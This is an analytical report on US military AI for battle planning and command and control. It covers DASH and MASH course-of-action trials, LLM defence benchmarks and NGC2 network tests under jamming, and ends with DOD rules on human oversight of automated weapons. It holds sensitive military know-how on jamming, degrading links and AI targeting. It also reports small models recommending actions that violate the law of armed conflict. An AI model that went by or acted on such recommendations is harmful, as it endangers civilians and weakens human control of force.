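In September 2025, DASH-3 moved from choosing weapons to generating full courses of action, with crews from the US, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures come from an official article on DVIDS, the military's media service, which also quotes Ohlund as saying that his team observed no hallucinations (false statements made up by the software).

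Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution when interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the crews under pressure with unfamiliar problems. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The crews normally use classified networks with real performance data, but here they had only unclassified approximations. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, much of it statistics on missiles and jammers, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how experienced planners perform on familiar tasks.

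The company behind the best tool had also converted all the spreadsheets and written material into a form its software could use. The experiment's planning times do not appear to include this work. If the conversion took 40 hours and each plan then saved 18 minutes, the tool would save time overall only after 133 plans. That could be worthwhile for a headquarters that plans constantly with the same data, but less so for one whose data arrives in a new format every day.

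Comparing the best of seven tools with typical people also favours the software. Suppose all seven were equally good, each with an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and the organisers scored 30 plans from each. The top score would still average about 93% through luck. The Air Force has not published the other six teams' scores, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 97% is due to luck.

It has not published the number of plans either. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, the software produced at least 29 plans (28 of 29 is 97%) and the crews at least 21. The plans probably weren't independent, since plans for the same problem tend to share mistakes. If they were, a gap between 97% and 48% would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with numbers that small. But with only four or five problems, one that the crews misunderstood could account for much of the gap.

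The organisers scored their own experiment and have not explained how. It matters whether the judges knew which plans came from software, because neat formatting can make a plan look better. It also matters what they counted as valid. *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, describes the score as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. A plan can pass that test and still be a bad idea. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point.

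DASH-3 mostly left out weather, which had caused the DASH-2 error that Claude described. The simulation could not fully model it, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now account for cloud.

Despite these problems, the speed is believable, and so is the finding that software handles 20 pages of new statistics better than a stressed crew does. But DASH-3 did not show that AI plans better than a trained staff. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps in developing a plan that forces can carry out.

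### Chained tools in 2026

The Air Force and Space Force combined several tools in May 2026, in an event called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) lists three functions for the tools: "Perceive Actionable Entity", which identified something that needed a response; "Match Effector", which matched it with weapons or other capabilities; and "Generate Battle Courses of Action", which wrote the plans. Different teams built the three tools in each simulation, and an "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

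This is useful progress because it lets the Air Force replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest. But errors accumulate when tools run in sequence. If the first of three tools mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, the other two can work correctly and still produce a plan to attack the fishing boat. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. If each is right 97% of the time, all three are right 91% of the time.

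The Air Force has not released measured results from MASH. Ohlund said data analysis was continuing and early trends mirrored the previous successes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The main figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team completed five or six taskings with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Some of the gain may come from the week's practice.

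Sochia's account implies that each tasking took roughly ten minutes. If the software took only seconds, as in DASH-2, people's work took up nearly all of that time. Making the software ten times faster would then barely help, and further gains would have to come from making its plans easier to read and check.

The next DASH took place in July 2026, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire) changed during the scenario while the crew was working. Software displayed measurements from each trial in real time, so developers could immediately compare runs with and without their tools. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes none of those measurements. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results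 depend on what an opponent does. This makes the problems more realistic but harder to score, because there may be no single right answer to compare a plan with.

| Event | What the tools did | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Supported one battle-management decision | Seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds; 70% valid in one case |
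| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generated COAs | Under a minute; best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identified, matched and planned in sequence | One participant's estimate of five or six times the output |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and generated COAs | No figures |

### Checking 6,000 plans

If a tool produces 6,000 plans in an hour for 20 problems and 70% are valid, 1,800 are invalid. (Officials did not say which tool in DASH-2 had the 70% rate, so the two figures may belong to different companies.) Checking all 6,000 plans at 30 seconds each would take one person 50 hours, so 50 people would have to work continuously to keep up.

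Nobody needs 300 plans for one problem, so a ranked list helps a great deal. An automatic check helps too. Suppose one catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It leaves 3,990 good plans and 180 bad ones. If the ranking is no better than chance at putting valid plans first, the options compare like this:

| What people read | Plans | Bad plans among them | Time at 30 seconds each |
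|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6,000 | 1,800 | 50 hours |
| Everything that passes the check | 4,170 | 180 | 35 hours |
| Top three per problem, without the check | 60 | 18 | 30 minutes |
| Top three per problem, after the check | 60 | 2 or 3 | 30 minutes |

A tool needs to rank plans to save time and check them automatically to reduce errors. Even with the 90 seconds it takes a person to read three plans, the software and its human checker are much faster than a staff that needs 16 minutes to write three.

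The ranking could also do worse than chance. Suppose 90 of the 300 plans for one problem use the infrared weapon, which can't detect the target through cloud. The software has no rule about cloud, and it gives these plans five extra points because the weapon is cheap. If the plans otherwise differ by less than five points, the 90 bad plans take the top 90 places. Someone who reads only the top three sees no valid plan, although 70% of the list is valid. In any ranking, plans whose scores are too high by mistake tend to rise to the top, and a longer list contains more of them.

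The 70% result from DASH-2 suggests that shared mistakes like this are common. If one change would have raised validity to 90%, about two thirds of the bad plans had the same cause. One new rule can therefore remove 1,200 bad plans from a list of 6,000, but the automatic check will pass all 1,200 until someone writes that rule.

A tool could reduce the risk by showing three plans that differ in weapon, route and timing, so that one missing rule is less likely to invalidate all three. It could also state what each plan assumes, such as "clear sky over the target". A reviewer can check a stated assumption like this against the forecast in a few seconds, whereas finding an unstated one requires an expert and probably takes more than 30 seconds.

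A War on the Rocks article argues that AI should let headquarters shrink, mainly by cutting the staff who produce information while keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it. This fits the arithmetic above, where the work moves from writing plans to checking them. But officers have traditionally learned to recognise bad plans by writing their own. The article also warns that staff who have lost the habit of planning without machines may be unable to do so when the network fails.

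### Language models on defence tasks

Benchmarks allow a more open comparison than the DASH events because researchers publish their methods. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI and Data Machines, is the benchmark closest to staff work. It tests mission analysis, which defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Twenty models had to write briefs listing the tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and upcoming decisions. The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for scoring the briefs.

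The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across all models, the results depended heavily on how much the model had to work out:

| What the item required | Share passed |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion from several documents | 49% |
| A judgement that no document stated | 33% |

Six in ten failures were omissions. In one brief, the model wrote only "willing regional partners", although it had a table naming the seven partner governments and a planner would need those names. A reviewer can't spot such omissions without knowing the source documents, which makes the checking problem worse than the calculation above suggests. The briefs also contained about four outright errors each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

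Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to high did not solve this. It changed their scores by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and sometimes lowered them. The content filter in Claude Fable 5.1 also cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief the model wrote for one of the ten crises.

No people wrote briefs for comparison, so the scores do not show that models are worse than people. A brief takes a planning team a week or more. Another language model graded the briefs and agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78% of the items where they had a majority, which is reasonable because the planners often disagreed with each other. The 62% is far below DASH-3's 97%. The two tests measured different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that the best DASH-3 company had tidied its documents first, while the models in MA-Bench had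 to work from messy ones.

Small models that could run near the front did much worse in another test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and scored their tactical decisions from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities. The three small models, with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, scored between 0.11 and 0.16 in cities. They also took 27 to 31 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop.

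The same study measured how often the models' recommendations respected the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6's did so 92% of the time, while those of Llama-3.2-3B, one of the small models, did so 31% of the time. Quantising Llama to 4 bits lowered its rate to 7.5%. Most violations occurred because the model failed to identify that a legal limit applied, for example because a building was a hospital. A separate rule check could catch some of these cases if the map data marks the hospital.

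Some caution is necessary with the large models' scores, because three of the nine also served as judges. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those they used. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between large and small models, because it is so wide.

Small models can learn military doctrine, though knowing doctrine is a different skill from proposing courses of action. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on US military publications and defence news. It correctly answered 86% of multiple-choice questions on that material, and GPT-5 answered 92%. A company could truthfully advertise such a model as close to GPT-5 on defence knowledge, but the test did not measure planning. The researchers released their work for research only and ruled out operational use.

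### Maven and the Agent Network

DOD already uses AI at scale in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform it is making the centre of CJADC2. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's language model Claude has been used in Maven during military operations to help analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets. Ranking targets is part of planning, but it does not specify which aircraft goes where, or when.

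Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that his command had used AI tools since the first day of Epic Fury, that year's US operation against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Software "bots" converted top-secret intelligence on threats to a lower classification and sent it to cockpits and drone crews in two or three seconds, which would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said the command had data showing that this had saved many aircraft.

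That is strong evidence that forces use AI in combat, but weaker evidence about COA tools or Maven. The bots delivered information, and the crew decided what to do with it. Conley did not give the data behind his claim, and it would be hard to establish how many aircraft would have been lost without the tool.

On 25 June 2026, DOD announced the Agent Network, its plan for bringing COA generation into regular use. AI agents would analyse operational data and recommend COAs through a common network, so units would not have to build their own tools. The CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and will start with decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

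DOD has not published any measurements of how good the agents' recommendations are. The project also raises the problem of chained errors on a larger scale than MASH does, because agents from several companies would pass results to each other and commanders would see only the final output.

### Plans built on old or missing data

A COA tool can follow every rule and still recommend something impossible if its data is outdated. In the port example, suppose the tool's last report from the Army battery is an hour old and shows four interceptors. The battery is closer than the destroyer and has a 90% chance of a hit. With ten points deducted per interceptor, one shot from the battery scores 80 points, so the tool ranks it above both of the destroyer's plans. The automatic check passes the plan because it uses the same outdated report. The commander orders the battery to fire and learns a minute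 later that it is empty, by which time the missile is 15 kilometres closer.

The more facts a plan depends on, the more likely it is that one of them has changed. If a plan depends on ten facts and each has a 95% chance of still being true, all ten are true only 60% of the time. A tool that produces valid plans 97% of the time with perfect data would then do so only about 58% of the time. If its plans depended on only four such facts, the rate would be 79%. A simple plan may therefore be the better choice when links are poor, even if it scores lower with perfect data.

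Missing data can do as much harm, depending on how the programmer handled it. If a tool treats an empty weather field as clear sky, it will propose the infrared weapon again. It could instead test each plan in both clear and cloudy weather and recommend one that works in either. It could also show the age of the data behind each plan and request a fresh report when the ranking depends on it. In the port example, one query to the battery would be enough. When jamming has cut the link, two headquarters may hold different data and so receive different recommendations from identical software.

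The published DASH and MASH results do not measure any of this. In DASH-3, the tools received a complete briefing. The rules of engagement changed partway through the July 2026 event, but the Air Force has not reported how the tools performed after the change. War on the Rocks warns that incomplete intelligence could lead to "elegant but flawed outputs" that only an experienced planner would catch.

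Two of the benchmarks partly test how models handle missing or unreliable information. Li and colleagues removed between 20% and 80% of the sentences in their scenarios, or replaced facts with conflicting reports, and found "catastrophic performance degradation" when information was missing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built gaps and unconfirmed reports into their documents. Experts had anticipated certain mistakes, and the models made them 44% of the time in the part of the brief that lists known facts. But both studies tested language models on written scenarios, not a complete tool with an optimiser, rule checks and live data, and neither gave people the same flawed information.

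The Air Force could fill this gap with little extra work because it already has the DASH-3 scenarios. It could rerun them for both the crews and the software with a tenth of the entries an hour old and another tenth missing. The crews would do worse too, but an experienced officer may notice that a battery has been firing all morning and ask how many interceptors it has left.

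## What field tests have shown under degraded communications

Field exercises test the network and its software together with the soldiers who depend on them. Most of the public results come from the US Army, which tested its NGC2 prototype in progressively larger exercises between September 2025 and July 2026. Army officers and contractors reported nearly all of these results and gave few measurements.

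### Brigades forced onto their backups

Ordinary brigades already face real jamming at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy there full-time, with equipment ranging from backpack jammers to copies of powerful Russian systems. Current and former officers of the regiment described the results in interviews for Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026).

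The regiment can't completely shut down a visiting brigade's communications, because the brigade can usually fall back on another link in its PACE plan. But that link may be a noisy voice radio or a slow text chat instead of a live map. Messages between headquarters and the front then take longer, decisions slow down, and the brigade's units stop coordinating, so the regiment can defeat them separately. These brigades would pass a test that only checked whether some link worked.

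The regiment has the same digital maps as visiting units, but it constantly sends information over every level of its PACE plan, so losing one link barely slows it down. Junior commanders at the front decide when to switch links. They also get far more practice than their counterparts in a normal brigade, with one captain averaging eight to ten simulated battles a year. A fair test of an automated network would therefore compare it with both well-practised soldiers and a typical brigade.

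The officers gave no measurements, and they were judging opponents they are supposed to beat. But they see many brigades, so the pattern is probably real. The regiment has also used AI to give false orders in visiting commanders' voices, which seems most dangerous to a unit that has fallen back on voice radio.

### The Ivy Sting series

The 4th Infantry Division turned Ivy Sting, its annual artillery exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, into a series of five NGC2 tests, each adding more equipment. In the first, in September 2025, soldiers fired the first live artillery missions using NGC2 (Heininger, 2025, *‘It’s about lethal formations’*). The software ran entirely on local equipment. In the second, it ran locally and in the cloud at the same time, with data from a drone and an artillery-locating radar, according to *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (ASDNews, 2025),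 which reads like the contractor's own account. By the fifth, in March 2026, the prototype also covered airspace management and mobile command posts (Hightree, 2026, *Ivy Sting 5 Sizzle Reel*).

The fourth, which ended on 6 February 2026, included the series' clearest public example of a lost connection. Soldiers without a satellite feed had to find a simulated jammer and destroy it with mortars (Defense One, 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott said his squadron was "essentially cut off from the division's cloud" but could still track the battle and carry out its tasks. He said data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions between squadron and division once the jamming stopped (DVIDS, 2026).

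Scott's account supports the basic design, in which local computers keep the applications running. But it omits how long the break lasted, how many updates were waiting, and whether the two maps disagreed after reconnection. In the earlier example of the truck in the orchard, software could merge two maps smoothly and still delete a real target. The squadron also knew it was facing a jammer, because finding it was part of the task.

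In August 2026, GAO summarised an Army Test and Evaluation Command report on an Ivy Sting event held that January and February. The evaluators said the event had advanced the AI applications and shared data between US and allied forces. They also found that the infrastructure hardware could support the software's demands. They called the transport layer resilient and effective, but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They left it to later events to test how the data layer and the cloud work together under simulated DDIL conditions.

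GAO does not explain whether the missing stress was traffic, jamming or both. A convincing test needs both at once. Suppose jamming cuts a link's capacity from 10 Mbit/s to 5. The link can handle heavy traffic of 6 Mbit/s without jamming and normal traffic of 3 Mbit/s with it, so it passes a separate test of each. When heavy traffic and jamming coincide, the backlog grows by 1 megabit every second. After ten minutes, a new message waits two minutes to be sent.

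### Ivy Mass and the imitation jammer

The division used NGC2 across two brigades, with a third in support, at Ivy Mass in May 2026. Its forces moved between Fort Carson and the Piñon Canyon training area, as Bailey and Walker (2026) describe in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. The commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, travelled in an armoured vehicle that served as the main "hub". Hubs carry enough computing power to run applications locally, and other vehicles connect to them.

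This time the Army attacked the network on a much larger scale. A Breaking Defense reporter spent time with the attackers for *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*. They had 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers, including a trailer-mounted one modelled on the latest threat known to US intelligence. Domestic rules prevented them from jamming GPS, so they used other devices to reproduce the effects.

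The Army also used the real-time network effects emulator (RNEE), which imitates jamming without transmitting anything. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, calls it a "bump in the cable". Engineers install the small box in line with a vehicle's communications equipment, where it can delay, slow or drop the data passing through it. The radio itself works normally, but the link appears to the soldier to be failing.

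RNEE does not disturb civilian satellite or phone networks, so the Army can avoid much of the coordination that live jamming requires. It can repeat a disruption exactly, which lets engineers compare two versions of the software under the same conditions. So far it covers low-orbit satellite links and 4G and 5G connections.

However, an emulator in the cable does not test the radio's own defences, such as a directional antenna, because no jamming reaches the antenna. The Army tested vehicle radios against electronic warfare separately in the laboratory and the field that spring, according to Feeney's *'Radio Rodeo' leverages C5ISR Center expertise, facilities to improve NGC2 tech* (2026). An emulator also makes the cause of a communications problem harder to diagnose than real jamming does, because a soldier who checks the airwaves for a jammer will find nothing and may blame the equipment.

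Soldiers at Ivy Mass struggled to recognise real jamming too. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, told Breaking Defense that weakening the division's links worked better than cutting them. His team also tried to vary its jamming at random. The soldiers had sensors that could detect jamming, but when they believed their own systems were at fault, they initially spent their time troubleshooting and didn't think to use the sensors.

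When a new system often fails without being jammed, operators are usually right to blame the equipment, which makes jamming easier to hide. Checking the sensors after every unexplained failure would help, but an electronic warfare technician said his unit's portable set could not properly assess jamming at certain frequencies. Developers are working on NGC2 algorithms to distinguish jamming from other failures.

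The emulator team also taught the soldiers that destroying the nearest jammer does not end the jamming. Suppose one jammer is 5 km from a receiver and three identical ones are 10 km away. In free space, each distant jammer delivers a quarter of the near one's power, so destroying the near one leaves 43% of the total. If the jamming was four times as strong as the signal before, it would still be 1.7 times as strong afterward.

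The main number published from Ivy Mass comes from a team leader quoted by Feeney, who said that reports about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The increase shows that the soldiers faced much more disruption and reported it, but not how often they restored their links or how long it took. The team recorded which workarounds the soldiers tried and how well each worked, so it should have better data. Bailey and Walker list shorter times from sensor to decision and better availability of critical systems among the exercise's goals, but give no results for either.

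The one public claim about automatic recovery is in Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*, a summary of a Business Insider report. The Army reportedly found NGC2 hard to stress at a Fort Carson exercise because the network would "heal itself". Ellis said it rerouted traffic internally after the jamming began, and the Army had to disable certain features to test it properly.

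This is encouraging, but the summary does not include how long rerouting took, whether milliseconds or minutes, or how many messages the network lost in the meantime. Switching off the features was a sensible way to make soldiers practise, but the Army could not measure how much the features helped unless it also ran the same attacks with them on.

### Capstone 6 in the desert

Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day event at Fort Irwin in July 2026, was the last test of the prototype. The event involved between 8,900 and 10,000 people, depending on the account, and more than 90 technologies. The division fought the same regiment that jams visiting brigades. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who directed the event, said the organisers "began to turn the dials up" as the division moved from west to east, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California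 desert* (2026).

The Army could also adjust the amount of traffic on the network by having computers simulate absent friendly and enemy units and send their messages through it. Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the simulations, compared this to a rheostat, a control that raises or lowers an electric current. The simulated traffic addresses part of the evaluators' complaint about Ivy Sting. But the Army was still developing its simulation of complex DDIL conditions, and Timm hoped to have a fuller model of effects such as jamming ready for the next experiment. Public accounts do not describe how heavily the opposing force jammed the division during the event.

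More than 100 assessors collected data. The most specific public figures come from a talk Ellis gave in August, reported in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*. He said that one leader saw a 60% increase in the volume of fires "coming at him" and that the division processed each target in under four minutes.

Ellis credited better targeting and use of data, but said the leader himself didn't know the cause. The 60% increase could also reflect more artillery or a different plan, and firing more shells does not mean hitting more targets. The article does not give the baseline for the 60%, explain when the four-minute clock started and stopped, or state whether anyone was jamming the links at the time. The figures suggest that NGC2 can speed up artillery, but they are weak evidence of how it performs when communications fail.

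The most independent account is DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), whose reporter spent four days at the exercise and spoke to dozens of soldiers. Soldiers at the front generally found the live location tracking and some AI applications useful, but they described overheating hardware, incomplete data in some applications and "semi-frequent connectivity issues". Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reported that others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

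Heat can also make jamming harder to recognize. An antenna that stops working at noon may look like a jammed one, and a soldier who has already seen several overheat will probably try cooling it with iced water before considering jamming.

### Lightning Surge

The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii has been testing a second NGC2 prototype from Lockheed Martin in a 2026 series called Lightning Surge. According to GAO, it used radios and other hardware from C2 Fix, the Army's earlier stopgap modernisation of its networks. The U.S. Army's *Technical firsts in INDOPACOM prove viability of Army 5G for NGC2* describes how soldiers rehearsed receiving digital fire missions at the guns during Lightning Surge 2 in February.

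There appear to be no public results from Lightning Surge under jamming. DefenseScoop reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for NGC2 and assigned Lockheed to help implement Anduril's product. Even good results from the earlier Lockheed software would therefore be limited evidence about what the Army now plans to field. Tests of the hardware and of links through jungle and mountains would still be useful.

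### Ready to scale, at an unknown cost

On 29 July 2026, the day Capstone 6 ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale. Delivery would begin with I Corps headquarters later that year, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough".

GAO's report came out three weeks later. The auditors approved of how the Army collected soldiers' feedback and adjusted its requirements, but found that the Army lacked the information to judge whether it could equip the whole force on time and within budget. The Army had a tentative goal of fielding NGC2 to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no schedule beyond fiscal 2027 showing which units would receive it each year.

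The goal looks tight but plausible. If the Army follows its plans, it will have equipped three divisions and one corps by the end of fiscal 2027. That leaves 11 units for the next five years, or 2.2 a year. When officials described yearly costs to GAO, they assumed two units a year, which would leave one unit unequipped after those five years.

It is harder to judge whether the Army can afford this. It requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026:

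| Layer | Request, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Application | 215 |
| Data | 140 |
| Infrastructure | 1,211 |
| Transport | 1,742 |

Officials put the cost of the 4th Infantry Division's equipment, software and licences at over $1 billion. At $1 billion each, 11 divisions would cost $11 billion, not counting the corps headquarters or years of support and replacements. This is a rough estimate, because lighter divisions should cost less than armoured ones.

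The Army had no life-cycle cost estimate for the whole effort. It planned one for the software programmes by the end of September 2026, but this would exclude the transport layer, which accounts for more than half of the 2026 request. GAO recommended a detailed fielding schedule and a total cost estimate, and DOD agreed to both. For fiscal 2027 the Army has requested nearly $4 billion, including $904 million for research and development, according to Terrill's *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026).

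The Army and GAO do not necessarily contradict each other, because a prototype can be good enough for the next headquarters even if nobody knows the cost of equipping all 15 units. Joe Welch, who runs the Army's C2 acquisition, told DefenseScoop that providing the data and application layers to higher headquarters is more straightforward than providing radios and small computers to units further down. That supports starting with I Corps headquarters. But heat and jamming do the most harm to front-line units, and there is much less published evidence for equipping them. General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the Army would abandon systems that did not perform as promised, though officials did not name any.

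### What a convincing test would measure

The first useful measurement is the time to restore service, from the start of a disruption until users can exchange messages again. Evaluators should publish the slowest cases as well as the typical one. If a network recovers from nine disruptions in two seconds each and from a tenth in 30 minutes, the median is two seconds and the average is about three minutes. A commander could not learn from either figure that one unit was out of contact for half an hour. Evaluators should also count the disruptions from which the network never recovered, because an average of successful recoveries leaves them out.

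Field tests should separately report the share of critical messages that arrive in time to be useful. Suppose soldiers send 1,000 messages, 50 of which are fire missions, and the network loses 30 fire missions but nothing else. The network has delivered 97% of all messages but only 40% of the fire missions. Soldiers also tend to stop sending when a link looks dead, and unsent messages don't count as lost. Automatic test messages sent on a fixed schedule would avoid this problem.

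Wrong automated changes are harder to count, because evaluators have to know the actual state of each link. RNEE could help, since its operators know when they disrupted a link. Evaluators could compare the operators' record with the network controller's log and count the times the controller left a healthy link, stayed on a bad one or cut off a unit. They should include periods without disruption, when every switch away from a working link may be a mistake. They also need enough trials, because a controller that makes no mistakes in 30 changes could still have a true error rate of almost 10% (at 95% confidence).

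To find out how much the automation contributes, the Army could repeat the same disruptions with the self-healing features on and off. Half the units should start with the features off, to avoid the practice effect that may have inflated the DASH-1 result.

The opponent in a test also needs time to adapt. At Ivy Mass, Brasher's team moved its busiest transmitters further back after finding that the division could detect its drones and jammers fairly accurately within a certain distance. But Brasher considered his team only moderately more experienced than the soldiers it was jamming. A harder test would give skilled attackers several days to study how the controller reacts, then compare the results from the first and last days. If delivery of critical messages fell from 95% to 70%, for example, commanders should plan on 70%.

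## Human oversight of decisions and of the network

DOD's main rule on human control of automated systems is Directive 3000.09. It governs weapons, so it applies when the destroyer in the port example fires at a cruise missile. It probably does not cover the software that routes the order to the ship, although that software can determine whether the order arrives.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

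The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither it nor the original 2012 version defines "appropriate" or requires a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the department had believed such weapons were prohibited.

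The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and prioritise possible targets by itself.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that people can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

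Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Among other things, they check that operators can understand the system and switch it off, and that tests included realistic enemy action. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The destroyer would probably qualify even if it fired by itself, because the exemption includes weapons located away from the base they defend. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, and the service that owns them has to watch for changes that require more testing.

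The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system, so on a plain reading it does not cover software that only manages communications. DOD does not seem to have published a ruling on network controllers, and some cases are borderline. For example, the directive could apply to software that manages the data link used to steer a missile in flight, because DOD's dictionary counts a weapon's "related equipment" as part of the weapon system.

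Software that passes targets from sensors to weapons is another borderline case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that DOD should treat this chain of software as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Even then, a controller that carries the chain's messages along with many other messages might not fall under that definition.

Operator-supervised weapons get their exemption because a person can stop them, but a remote operator needs a link to do so, and an automated network controller that the directive does not cover can drop that link. The directive partly addresses this problem by listing jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. It also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its operator's limits to end the engagement or request more operator input. Without a link, the weapon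 can only end the engagement.

The 2012 version explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not to pick new targets when they lost communications. The 2023 version omits that sentence, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a strategy to make the military "AI-first" and remove bureaucratic barriers, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy*. A January order also required DOD to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that DOD then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.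 If vendors can no longer set such limits by contract, only the law and DOD's own rules remain as limits, which makes the wording of the directive more important.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). DOD had until 3 September to produce it and must review the directive every year after that. No new version appears to have been announced publicly, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text is still in force.

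A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how DOD would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire from autonomous systems (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

Another part of the White House memorandum matters more for network controllers, because it requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Unlike the directive, this requirement covers AI that only manages communications. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is hard to achieve under jamming, because headquarters cannot monitor or correct a controller it cannot reach. Someone on the cut-off side would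 need a display of what the controller is doing and the authority to override it, but the memorandum does not specify who.

DOD also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates actions, according to the same document. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report.

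A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That describes a stricter practice than the 2023 directive requires, but the statement does not define "critical". Firing a missile is clearly critical, but dropping the messages of a unit about to come under fire may not count if DOD treats it as a network setting.

A more specific rule, on software development, took effect on 8 September. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers scripts as well as programs, so a language-model agent that repairs a network by writing a configuration script might need approval. However, the rule is aimed at developers, and it is unclear whether it applies to an agent working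 on a live network.

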